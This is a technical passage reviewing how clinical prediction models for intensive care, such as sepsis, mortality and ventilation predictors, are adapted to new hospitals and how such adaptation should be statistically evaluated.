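| Local training | Many records and outcomes | Nothing |

### Training on many hospitals

A relationship that holds in several hospitals is more likely to hold in a new one. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) trained one model across the many US hospitals in the eICU database. The model did well at hospitals outside its training data, even compared with a model retrained on a hospital's own patients.

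The results across countries are less encouraging. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) used 334,812 stays from eICU, MIMIC-IV and one database each from Amsterdam and Switzerland to train and test networks that predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. A network's AUROC fell by as much as 0.21 when they tested it on a different database. Networks trained on three databases and tested on the fourth did about as well as the best of the three single-database networks, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a hospital without outcome data can't know which single source would suit it best. However, the pooled networks often overestimated risks.

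Rockenschaub and colleagues also show that a model can maintain its AUROC on a new dataset and still perform well below a model trained on that dataset. Their sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 there.

Some training algorithms are designed to make a model rely only on relationships that several hospitals share. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five, and none was consistently better than ordinary pooled training. One of them, VREx, penalises a model whose error varies between the training hospitals. It raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 on the Swiss data but lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 on each of the other three databases. A new hospital couldn't have known in advance which result to expect.

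Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, got better results with SLDG, which doesn't use hospital labels. It groups the training patients separately by each kind of information, such as diagnoses or treatments, and trains a small classifier for each group. A new patient's predicted risk is a weighted average of the classifiers' predictions, with more weight on the groups the patient resembles. They trained on eICU hospitals in three US regions and tested on those in the Midwest.

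| Task | Ordinary training, other regions | SLDG, other regions | Training on the Midwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.839 |
| Readmission within 15 days | 0.510 | 0.623 | 0.677 |

SLDG recovered more than half of the lost AUROC on both tasks without any Midwest data. The Midwest was chosen because it had the largest loss in a pilot study, so there would probably be less AUROC to recover in other regions. The second test, on MIMIC-IV, used later patients from the same Boston hospital, so it tests a change of period rather than hospital.

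The largest study of this kind is by Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. It covers 400,000 patients in nine databases from three continents. Anchor regression starts from ordinary regression and adds a penalty if the model's predictions are too high on average in one database and too low in another. Let $\bar r_e$ be the average error in database $e$, which has $n_e$ observations:

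$$\min_\beta\ \sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i\beta)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big]$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary regression, and larger values penalise the differences more. The idea is that some relationships depend on local habits. For example, drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, but how strongly their use predicts death depends on how sick a patient must be before doctors prescribe them.

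Londschien and colleagues also built a version with decision trees. For predicting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, it lowered the squared error by about 1% on four of the nine databases and by about 3% on a Chinese children's hospital, the most unusual of the nine. Even a 1% gain matters, because for several databases a model trained only on local data would have needed about twice as many patients to match the improved model. But $\gamma$ is hard to choose, because leaving out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals.

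Pooling may also help less with differences in what staff measure and when. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that a model that transfers to new patients may not transfer to new measurement practices, and leaves open whether training on more varied hospitals would help.

### Unlabelled records collected in advance

A hospital that has no outcome data may still have a year of past records. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses those records to train a new model before deployment. *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series* (Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang, 2022) introduces CLUDA, which trains one network on the source hospital's records and outcomes together with the target hospital's records.

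The network has four goals during training:

- It predicts the source patients' outcomes.
- A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the features which hospital a patient came from, and the encoder learns features that make this difficult.
- The software alters each record in two ways, for example by cutting off part of the history or adding noise. The encoder learns to give both versions similar features, and to give other patients different ones.
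- The software finds the source patient most similar to each target patient, and the encoder moves the target patient's features closer to that patient's.

Ozyurt and colleagues tested CLUDA in both directions between MIMIC-IV and an Amsterdam database. Decompensation is a rapid deterioration in the patient's condition. The figures are AUROCs.

| Task | Direction | No adaptation | CLUDA | Ordinary training on the target's outcomes |
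|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Boston to Amsterdam | 0.709 | 0.739 | 0.721 |
| Death | Amsterdam to Boston | 0.774 | 0.789 | 0.831 |
| Decompensation | Boston to Amsterdam | 0.771 | 0.791 | 0.813 |
| Decompensation | Amsterdam to Boston | 0.745 | 0.774 | 0.831 |

The gains of 0.015 to 0.030 are similar to AdaTTT's on MIMIC-IV or a little larger. In the first row, CLUDA even beat a model trained on Amsterdam's own outcomes, but probably not because it corrected for differences between the hospitals. CLUDA also raised the AUROC for death from 0.721 to 0.750 when both the training outcomes and the test patients came from Amsterdam. That gain of 0.029 is almost the same as the gain after the move from Boston, so a better network may explain most of the gain after the move. The last row is more convincing evidence of adaptation, because CLUDA gained 0.029 on the move to Boston but only 0.001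 when both the training outcomes and the test patients came from Boston.

Ten other adaptation methods did little to improve predictions. For predicting death, their AUROCs ranged from 0.707 to 0.726 in Amsterdam and from 0.747 to 0.778 in Boston, and several were worse than no adaptation.

CLUDA also has a practical disadvantage compared with test-time training, because it needs both hospitals' patient records in one place. Since it learns nothing about outcomes at the target hospital, it can't correct for a different treatment rule either.

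### Recalibration with a few outcomes

Once the target hospital has some outcomes, the cheapest correction is to leave the model alone and adjust its risks. Recalibration does this with two numbers, an intercept $a$ and a slope $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's risk and $p'$ is the corrected risk. The intercept $a$ multiplies every patient's odds by $e^a$, and the slope $b$ spreads the risks out or pulls them together. With $a=-0.5$ and $b=0.7$, for example, a 1% risk becomes 2.4%, a 20% risk becomes 19% and an 80% risk becomes 62%. As long as $b$ is positive, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change.

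Elayan and colleagues describe how to estimate the intercept and slope by logistic regression. To estimate the intercept $a$, the regression fixes the slope at 1 and finds the value of $a$ at which the expected number of events equals the observed number. To estimate the slope, the regression uses the model's log-odds as its only input.

Estimating the intercept this way is safer than assuming label shift and adjusting the predictions for the new event rate. If a hospital has more events only because it has more high-risk patients, the regression doesn't change the predicted risks, which are already correct, while the odds formula would raise them. To estimate the intercept, the hospital needs only the number of events among the patients who had predictions, but to estimate the slope it has to link each outcome to the patient's predicted risk.

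More precise recalibration requires more events. When events are rare, the standard error of $a$ is about $1/\sqrt{E}$, where $E$ is the number of events. The standard error of $b$ is about $1/(s\sqrt{E})$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the log-odds among patients with the event. For a calibrated model with an AUROC of about 0.76, $s$ is roughly 1 if the log-odds follow a normal distribution. The table shows where 95% of estimates would fall if the model were already perfectly calibrated.

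| Events | Estimated odds factor $e^a$ (correct value 1) | Estimated slope $b$ (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.61 to 1.63 | 0.51 to 1.49 |
| 50 | 0.76 to 1.32 | 0.72 to 1.28 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 400 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

About 100 events are therefore enough to estimate the odds factor to within roughly 20% and the slope to within 0.2. At the rates in Lu and Nemati's test groups, collecting that many would take about six months at Site A and fourteen months at Site B.

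Recalibration needs fewer events when the model is badly wrong, because it helps on average when it removes more error than it adds by chance. If the odds are off by a factor of 2.44, a dozen events are plenty. Breaking even takes about 30 events if the odds are off by a factor of 1.2, and about 25 if the calibration slope is 0.8. With fewer events than that, a hospital would do better to keep the original risks or correct only the intercept.

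### Fine-tuning Vent.io for Boston

Recalibration couldn't have fixed Vent.io in Boston, because the model ranked patients poorly there. Its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.908 where it was developed. (This is a 20% drop, though Lu and Nemati describe it as about 12%.) After Lam and colleagues trained the network further on Boston outcomes, its AUROC rose to 0.873.

They also varied how much of the Boston training data they used. With 25% or more, the model met their standard for acceptable performance, an AUROC of at least 0.85. That isn't a small amount of data for one hospital, although they call it small. If they kept 20% of the 35,534 Boston stays for testing, as in their plan for new hospitals, 25% of the rest is about 7,100 stays, around 1,100 of which ended in ventilation. At the rate of Vent.io's first month in San Diego, it would take just over two years to collect 7,100 stays and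 nearly six to see 1,100 ventilated patients.

At the same rate, the five months of records their plan requires would leave only about 64 ventilated patients for tuning. The Boston experiment doesn't show that so few would be enough.

Some of the recovery may also be less useful than it looks, because the Boston data probably include patients who were already on a ventilator. Training on Boston outcomes could teach a network to recognise those patients, which would raise the AUROC without giving doctors any earlier warning.

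Lam and colleagues first ran Vent.io in San Diego in silent mode for one month, scoring patients live without showing staff the alerts. The model caught 63% of the patients who went on a ventilator, and 23.5% of its alerts were right. They plan to check the AUROC every month and, if it falls below 0.85, train the model further on the previous four months of data. This check is noisy because there are only about 16 events a month. If each stay counts as one observation, a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC below 0.85 by chance in about one month in six.

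### Five strategies for predicting sepsis

Tranchellini and colleagues compared most of the options that use local outcomes in one experiment. They used 216,536 adult intensive care stays from eICU (123,413 stays), MIMIC-IV (63,425) and HiRID, a Swiss database (29,698). Sepsis occurred in 10,817 of the stays. Three kinds of neural network predicted sepsis six hours ahead from 48 measurements that all three databases record, and from basic facts such as age.

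Between 18 and 29 measurements differed significantly between any two databases. The two American databases had the most, 29, but this is misleading because large samples make even tiny differences significant. Only 7 measurements differed by a medium or large amount between the American databases, compared with 16 and 18 in the pairs that included a Swiss database. At least one difference looks like a fault in the data pipeline. The share of band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others, perhaps because the laboratories report it differently.

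They compared five strategies:

- Generalisation uses the source model unchanged.
- Transfer learning continues training the source model on local outcomes. They call it fine-tuning if only the last layers change and retraining if all the weights do.
- Target training builds a new model from local data alone.
- Supervised domain adaptation trains on both hospitals' outcomes and adds a penalty if the two hospitals' features differ. One version, CORAL, compares covariance matrices, much as TTT++ does. The other, MMD, compares the distributions more generally.
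- Fusion training pools both hospitals' data without a penalty.

The table shows the AUROC of a convolutional network, the type that transferred best, for generalisation and for target training on increasing shares of the local data.

| From → to | No local data | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV → HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
| eICU → HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
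| HiRID → MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.718 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| HiRID → eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

At the Swiss hospital, the MIMIC-IV model had an AUROC of 0.676 without any local data, and a model trained on all the local data reached 0.748. A local model trained on 5% of the Swiss data (about 1,200 stays and 76 sepsis cases) did much worse than the MIMIC-IV model. Local models overtook models imported from another database at between 150 and 760 sepsis cases, depending on the pair of databases.

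These crossing points are rough because Tranchellini and colleagues trained each network with a single random seed, and the Swiss test set has only 170 stays with sepsis. Counting each stay once, a test set with so few sepsis stays gives a standard error of about 0.02, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two strategies is weak evidence that one is better.

The best strategy depended on the amount of local data. With up to 8,000 local stays, retraining did best on average, followed by fusion training. Between 8,000 and 32,000 stays, supervised domain adaptation did best and varied least. Above that, fusion training had the highest AUROC across all three kinds of network, while target training had the highest AUPRC relative to the event rate. For the convolutional network alone, retraining was best in this range. Fine-tuning only the last layers, a common approach in earlier sepsis studies,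 consistently did poorly.

The weak results of fine-tuning suggest that the source model's features were part of the problem. That fits the reasoning behind test-time training, which changes the encoder and leaves the prediction head alone. But retraining used outcomes to decide how to change the features, and test-time training has to do so without them. Tranchellini and colleagues didn't include any test-time method, so their ranking can't show whether one would have beaten the unchanged model, or how many local outcomes another method would need to match it.

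They also didn't report calibration. They gave sepsis cases extra weight when training their networks, which inflates predicted risks, so the models would need recalibration before staff could read their outputs as probabilities.

### When outside data stops helping

A hospital with some outcomes can train a model on both its own patients and another hospital's. Elayan and colleagues do this, but give source patients less weight the less they resemble the target patients. A simple model uses the measurements alone to estimate the probability that a patient belongs to the target group. Suppose there are 4,000 source and 1,000 target patients. A source patient with a 5% probability of belonging to the target group gets a weight of $(0.05/0.95)\times 4=0.21$. One with a 30% probability would get 1.71, but the method caps the weight at 1.

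One study tested a reweighted model on 166,394 Swedish heart attack patients, using earlier patients as the source and later ones as the target. Of these patients, 351 had a cardiac arrest within 90 days of leaving hospital. When there were few later patients and the two groups overlapped, the reweighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98 (1 is ideal), better than the alternatives. With enough later patients, a model trained only on them was slightly better, at 0.95 against 0.92. When the groups didn't overlap, reweighting made no difference.

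Londschien and colleagues combine the two sources in another way. They start from the coefficients of the outside model, $\beta_{\text{source}}$, and penalise the local model for moving away from them:

$$\min_\beta\ \sum_{i\in\text{target}}(y_i-x_i\beta)^2+\alpha\,\lVert\beta-\beta_{\text{source}}\rVert^2$$

With only a few local patients, the penalty keeps the model close to the original. As local patients accumulate, their data outweigh the penalty. For decision trees, these methods keep each tree's questions and update only the values at the ends of its branches.

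In the same study, the best method depended on the number of local patients. The outside model did best unchanged with very few, updating it on local outcomes did best with more, and a model trained only on local data did best with many. For five of the nine databases, the outside data were as useful as 1,500 to 15,000 local patients and added nothing once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 of its own. At San Diego's rate of 276 stays a month, collecting 1,500 patients would take about five months and 10,000 about three years. The outcomes were kidney injury, circulatory failure and two blood values, so the figures for ventilation could differ.

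For a large intensive care model by Burger and colleagues, quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data. But outside data helps less when the patients differ from the local ones. For predicting blood values at the Chinese children's hospital, data from hundreds of thousands of outside patients, nearly all of them adults, helped only as much as data from about 100 local children.

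## What kind of test shows that adaptation helped?

Suppose a hospital runs an adapted ventilator model on last year's patients and gets an AUROC of 0.85, while the original model gets 0.84. The updates may have improved the predictions, but the adapted model could also be a better network that would have scored 0.85 with its updates switched off. Its developers might have tried twenty settings on these patients and kept the best one, or the model might have suited a few patients by chance. Each part of a good test rules out one of these alternative explanations.

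### Hospitals that contributed nothing to the model

Splitting one hospital's patients at random, as most of TAMER's experiments do, leaves no difference between hospitals for the updates to correct. Splitting by insurance type, as the TableShift mortality task does, creates a difference between the groups, but the same staff order the tests and the same software prepares the data. The two MIMIC databases come from the same hospital and share some patients, so they don't count as two hospitals either.

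Small details can also leak information about the target hospital into the model. The averages that Vent.io's software uses to fill long gaps have to come from the source hospitals, as do the constants that rescale each input, the choice of inputs and the alert threshold.

Testing at one new hospital isn't enough, because the benefit of adaptation can vary widely between hospitals. AdaTTT's gain was more than five times as large in Boston as at Site B, so it is hard to predict the gain at a third hospital. The hospitals in eICU have about 1,000 stays each on average, so researchers who train on part of the database can hold out dozens of hospitals for testing.

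### The same network with its updates off

A test of adaptation needs a control that runs the same trained model without updating it. Otherwise, a gain from better training looks like a gain from adaptation. In Sun and colleagues' test on new photographs, nearly half of the improvement came from better training.

A gain over this control may still not come from adapting to the new hospital. Two extra runs that take little compute would help to check. The first repeats the comparison on fresh patients from the source hospital. If the updates add as much there, they are correcting something other than the change of hospital. The second updates the model on a different patient's record just before each prediction. If the wrong record works as well as the right one, the model isn't learning anything useful about the patient whose risk it is predicting.

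The unadapted model should also be good. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that very simple baselines can match sophisticated methods when tuned properly, and recommends adapting the most robust model available.

### Patients in the order they arrive

The order of the test cases can greatly affect the results of a model that updates on batches or keeps its changes, but it doesn't affect a model that never changes or resets after every patient. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an image network trained on photographs on PACS, a collection that also contains paintings, cartoons and sketches. They adapted the network by recomputing the normalisation statistics from each batch of 64 pictures and averaging the predictions for each picture and its mirror image. Adaptation worked well when the pictures arrived mixed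 or one style at a time. When they arrived sorted by subject, the adapted network's accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadapted network.

*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) compared no adaptation with four adaptation methods on the same sets of images, each in two orders, one random and one with related images close together. The best of the five options differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs on one benchmark and in 33 of 36 on another.

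Intensive care patients don't arrive in random order. Flu patients come in winter, and a model run every hour scores nearly the same patients as it did an hour earlier. A test that shuffles the records removes this order. Public databases don't fully preserve it, because they disguise dates to protect privacy. MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates by a random amount and gives the true period only to within three years. A proper test of a method that keeps its changes from one patient to the next therefore needs a hospital's own records.

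The batches should also be as small as the hospital's. Jhawar and Wang analyse a simple case with two equally common classes, whose values are centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The new site adds a constant $\delta$ to every value. The model can leave its decision boundary at zero or move it to the average of $n$ new cases, which is roughly $\delta$ plus some chance error. Moving it helps only if the shift is larger than about

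$$\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, this limit is 0.16 for batches of 200 and 0.50 for batches of 20. If the shift is 0.3, adaptation would look useful in a test with batches of 200 but do harm in a unit with 20 beds.

The test should also use the real event rate, because many adaptation methods depend on it, as feature standardisation did in the blood-cell study. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), a benchmark of ten methods on images, reports that most did worse than no adaptation when class frequencies changed a lot.

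### Settings chosen before anyone sees the outcomes

A test-time method has many settings, including the step size, the number of steps, the batch size and how much of the record to hide. Suppose researchers try twenty combinations, none of which helps, and the measured gains vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.005. On average, the best of the twenty will appear to gain 0.009, nearly as much as AdaTTT gained at Site A.

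Kim and colleagues write that tuning on the test set "would be considered cheating", and they tuned the methods they compared with AdapTable on a separate dataset. Much image research has been less careful. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* that most papers on new methods don't explain how they chose their settings. They tested seven methods on five image datasets and compared several ways to choose the settings. The table shows the accuracy (%) of four methods on one set of corrupted images, where the unadapted network scored 53.6%.

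| Settings chosen by | TENT | EATA | SAR | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the test labels | 60.2 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| 100 labelled test images | 59.2 | 62.0 | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| Accuracy on a different dataset | 59.6 | 61.9 | 45.7 | 61.1 |
| Lowest entropy on the test images | 5.3 | 21.0 | 11.7 | 61.0 |

Choosing settings with all the test labels makes every method look good, but a hospital with no outcomes can't do that. Choosing them by lowest entropy needs no labels, but it ruined three of the four methods. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) shows how this can go unnoticed. On images that arrived in related runs, entropy fell steadily during adaptation even while accuracy was collapsing at two of three learning rates. MEMO was the only tuned method whose results barely depended on the settings, and it resets the model after every image, which is another argument for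 resetting.

Rankings also depended on how Cygert and colleagues chose each method's settings. When they used all the test labels, EATA ranked second and TENT sixth, but TENT beat EATA under four of the five ways of choosing without those labels. Choosing with test labels favours methods with many settings, because trying more combinations gives more chances of a good score by luck.

Researchers with data from several source hospitals can choose settings by treating each hospital in turn as the new one. They train on the others, adapt on the left-out hospital's records without its outcomes, and use its outcomes only to score the result. They keep the settings that do best on average and write them down before looking at any target outcomes. The closest equivalent in Cygert and colleagues' study, choosing settings on a different dataset, did at least as well as using 100 labelled images in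 17 of 30 comparisons. But it doesn't always work, as SAR's 45.7% shows. Tuning only on source-hospital patients, as Lu and Nemati did, also avoids using target outcomes, but it doesn't show which settings suit a move to another hospital.

### What the hospital could have done instead

An adapted model can beat an unadapted one and still not be worth installing, because the hospital has simpler options. For example, recalibration could probably lower the Brier score at Site A by far more than AdaTTT did.

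In a fair comparison, researchers go through the target hospital's records in order and give each alternative only the outcomes known by then. After 16, 50 and 100 events, they recalibrate the original model, train a copy of it further on the same events, and test all the models on later patients. To judge how well adaptation ranks patients, the relevant comparison is with the further-trained copy. The number of events at which the alternatives overtake the adapted model shows how much local data adaptation replaces. If they overtake it after 20 events, adaptation saves a hospital like Site A about five weeks of waiting. The researchers should also recalibrate the adapted model, since a hospital could do both.

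A few outcomes can also help decide whether to use the adapted model at all. In one PACS experiment by Zhang and colleagues, always using the adapted predictions lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. They then labelled three images per batch, picked from those on which the adapted and original predictions disagreed most, and used the adapted predictions only if these made fewer errors on the three. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on the images they hadn't labelled.

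This wouldn't work as well in a hospital. At an event rate of 5.2%, a group of three patients has no events 85% of the time. Even 100 patients include only about five events. An AUROC of 0.85 based on five events has a standard error of about 0.11. A hospital needs months of outcomes before it can choose between two versions of a model this way.

### How large a gain can arise by chance

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ from $n_1$ patients with the event and $n_0$ without:

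$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Site A had 104 ventilated patients among 1,835. With $A=0.85$, $Q_1$ is 0.739 and $Q_2$ is 0.781. The three terms in the numerator are 0.13, 1.7 and 101, and the denominator is 180,024, which gives a standard error of 0.024. Nearly all of this error comes from the small number of ventilated patients, so doubling the number of unventilated patients would hardly change it.

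Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise than comparing them on different patients, because a patient who is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the two estimates have a correlation of $r$ and the same standard error $SE$, the standard error of their difference is $SE\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With $r=0.9$, that is 0.011 at Site A. The table gives the same calculation for all three of Lu and Nemati's test groups.

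| Test group | AdaTTT's gain | Standard error of the gain, $r=0.9$ | Standard error of the gain, $r=0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Site B | 0.0035 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the gain at Site A is smaller than its standard error, and only the gain on MIMIC-IV is clearly more than chance. With a correlation of 0.98, the gain at Site A would just reach statistical significance. The gain at Site B could easily be chance in either case. Five small update steps may well change the predictions so little that the correlation is 0.98, but Lu and Nemati don't report it.

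The standard error reported for AdaTTT at Site A, 0.0005, measures only the randomness of the algorithm. Running the updates 2,000 times instead of 20 would shrink it to 0.00005 without adding any patients.

### The paired bootstrap

Researchers who have both models' predictions can use a paired bootstrap, so they don't need to guess the correlation. The software randomly draws as many patients as the test group contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes both models' AUROCs on this draw and records the difference. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval for the gain.

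The five invented patients from the ventilator example show why this is useful. The model ranked C, who went on a ventilator, below B, who didn't. Suppose adaptation changes only C's predicted risk, from 10% to 22%, which moves C above B and raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 1. About a third of the draws leave C out, and in those the AUROC is the same with and without adaptation. The interval therefore includes zero, as it should when the whole gain comes from one patient.

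Researchers have to resample whole patients rather than hourly predictions, because 50 predictions for one patient are not 50 independent observations. If the model keeps its changes from one patient to the next, each prediction also depends on the patients who came before. Researchers can then resample whole weeks of admissions instead and rerun the adaptation on each new sequence.

Zhu and colleagues resampled their test patients 100 times for each model, but they report the spread of each score, not of the gain. They also report that TAMER's improvements were significant in paired t-tests for all datasets and backbones. Those tests can hardly have accounted for chance variation among patients, because one AUPRC rose only from 53.21 to 53.24, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. A t-test that treats resamples as independent observations has a fault similar to that of Lu and Nemati's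 standard errors, because drawing more resamples makes the result look more certain.

### Pooling over hospitals

Pooling results from several hospitals can reveal a gain that could not be detected at any one of them. The usual method weights each hospital's gain by one over its squared standard error. With the standard errors for $r=0.9$, the pooled gain for Site B and MIMIC-IV is 0.012, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.024.

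That interval applies only to these two hospitals. A hospital considering the model also needs to know how much the gain varies between hospitals. Suppose the true gain averages 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between hospitals, and each hospital has about 100 events, which adds a sampling error of 0.011. The average over three hospitals then has a standard error of 0.009, nearly as large as the gain itself. Researchers would need about 17 hospitals to have an 80% chance of detecting the average gain. Although that average is positive, adaptation would truly worsen the rankings at about one hospital in six.

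### Net benefit

Staff experience a model mainly as alerts, and a better AUROC doesn't guarantee better alerts. Net benefit combines true and false alerts into one number, using the risk at which staff think it is worth acting. A unit that acts at a 10% risk accepts nine false alerts for each true one. With $n$ patients and an alert threshold $p_t$,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true alerts}}{n}-\frac{\text{false alerts}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

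Suppose 52 of 1,000 patients go on a ventilator. At the 10% threshold, the original model gives 30 true and 150 false alerts, for a net benefit of $0.030-0.150/9=0.0133$. The adapted model gives 32 true and 190 false alerts, for a net benefit of $0.032-0.190/9=0.0109$. It finds two more patients but gives 40 more false alerts, and this unit would accept only 18. Both models are still better than no model, since alerting on nobody has a net benefit of zero and alerting on everybody has a net benefit of −0.053.

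The adapted model might do worse here only because its updates raised every patient's predicted risk. Recalibrating both models on the same outcomes before comparing them would remove that difference. Two extra true alerts could also easily be due to chance, so net benefit needs a bootstrap interval.

### When some patients have no recorded outcome

The outcomes so far have been complete, because the record shows who went on a ventilator. Many other outcomes are recorded only for patients who were tested. A model might predict a raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, but the record contains troponin only for patients whose doctors ordered it. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate how well a model will do at a new hospital when the source hospital has outcomes for only some patients and the new hospital has none.

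Suppose 80% of the source hospital's patients are young and 20% are old, and doctors test half of the young and a tenth of the old. The model's average error is 0.10 for young patients and 0.40 for old ones. At the target hospital, half of the patients are old, so the true average error there is 0.25. Averaging over the tested source patients gives 0.114. Reweighting them to correct only for who got tested gives 0.16, and correcting only for the mix of patients gives 0.15. Correcting for both gives 0.25.

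This works under four assumptions. Testing may depend only on recorded facts about the patient, and the risk for given measurements must be the same at both hospitals. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being tested, and the source hospital must have treated every kind of patient that the target hospital treats. Ulichney and Coston compared four estimators:

- The plug-in estimator reweights the tested source patients for both problems, as in the example.
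- An estimator for covariate shift corrects for the mix of patients but not for selective testing.
- An estimator for selective labels corrects for the testing but not for the mix of patients.
- Their own estimator uses double machine learning. It predicts the model's error for each target patient, averages these predictions, and then corrects the average using how far the tested source patients' errors differed from what it predicted for them.

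Let $R=1$ for source patients and 0 for target patients, $D=1$ for tested patients, and $L$ be the model's error on a patient. Their estimate of the error at the target hospital is

$$\hat\psi=\frac{1}{n\hat\rho}\sum_i\left[\frac{R_iD_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\,\hat g(X_i)\big(L_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\big)+(1-R_i)\,\hat\mu(X_i)\right].$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the predicted error, $\hat\pi$ the estimated chance of being a tested source patient, $\hat g$ the estimated chance of being a target patient, and $\hat\rho$ the share of target patients. The remaining bias depends on the error in $\hat\mu$ multiplied by the errors in the weights, so if each is off by 10%, the result is off by roughly 1%.

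They tested the estimators on eICU. The source was hospital 208, a large non-teaching hospital in the South whose patients are close to the database's average. The targets were hospital 443, which has younger patients and more African American patients, hospital 199, which has more white patients, and hospital 283, which has older patients. To know the true error, they simulated outcomes that were more common in older patients and testing that missed those patients to increasing degrees. Their estimator had the least bias at all three targets. The covariate-shift estimator overestimated the error, more so as testing became more selective, and the selective-labels estimator was about right only at hospital 208. Their estimator had a smaller advantage in total error (root mean squared error). The covariate-shift estimator did about as well at hospital 443, the selective-labels estimator did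 about as well at hospital 199, and the results for hospital 283 were too uncertain to rank.

They then used real test results for four outcomes, including raised troponin and low blood oxygen. For low blood oxygen at hospital 199, and for a marker of heart strain at hospitals 443 and 199, the raw source figure and the estimator for selective labels gave clearly lower error estimates than their own estimator. The true errors are unknown, so this shows that the choice of estimator matters but not which one was right.

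Their measure of error, the average absolute difference between predicted risk and outcome, is also a poor one for risks. If a patient's true risk is 20%, predicting 20% gives an expected absolute error of 0.32, while predicting zero gives 0.20. The method accepts other measures, so a hospital could use the squared difference, as in the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the predicted risk is correct.

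The study evaluates a fixed model. A method that resets after every patient, such as AdaTTT, is also a fixed rule apart from its random masking, because the same record always leads to the same updates. A hospital could therefore use the estimator to compare AdaTTT with its no-update control before it has any outcomes. The estimator doesn't apply to a model that keeps its changes from one patient to the next. It also assumes there is no concept shift, and when Ulichney and Coston broke that assumption in simulations, all four estimators became increasingly biased. The estimator can therefore help screen out a bad model early, but it can't show that adaptation works under a different treatment rule.

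### Counting the harm

An average gain can hide losses at some hospitals and for some patients. Zhang and colleagues measure such losses with "net batch harm". They add up the extra errors in only the batches where the adapted model did worse than the unadapted one, then divide by the number of images. For the sorted PACS images, this harm was 32.4 points, while average accuracy fell by 28.3. Gains in other batches must therefore have offset about 4 points of the harm. Zhang and colleagues also count "new errors", which are predictions that were correct before adaptation and wrong after it.

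The same measures work with hospitals in place of batches, but measurement error will make adaptation look harmful at some hospitals. If adaptation truly raises the AUROC by 0.010 everywhere and each measurement has a standard error of 0.011, about 18% of hospitals, or about three of 17, will still show a loss.

For individual patients, the most relevant new errors are lost alerts. In the net benefit example, the adapted model's 32 true alerts might consist of 27 that the original model also gave and five new ones. Three patients for whom the original model gave an alert would then go on a ventilator without one.

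Researchers should report results separately for groups such as older patients, ethnic minorities and patients with few recorded tests, who provide the least data for the updates. A single hospital has too few events for this. For example, a group with a fifth of Site A's patients would have about 21 events, and the standard error of its gain would be 0.024 at a correlation of 0.9. Researchers therefore need to name a few groups in advance and pool each one across many hospitals.

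### Silent running, then a randomised trial

A model tested on past records can use results that it wouldn't have had in time. For example, a blood result may carry the time the nurse drew the sample, even though it reached the system two hours later. A silent trial, like Vent.io's first month in San Diego, avoids this problem by running on live data with alerts hidden. The adapted model, its no-update control and a recalibrated version can all run at once on the same patients without influencing care.

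The number of events is again the obstacle. Detecting a gain of 0.010 with 80% probability takes about 930 events if the correlation is 0.9, and about 190 if it is 0.98. Site A had about 17 events a month, so one such hospital would need between eleven months and four and a half years. Ten such hospitals pooling their events could finish in one to six months.

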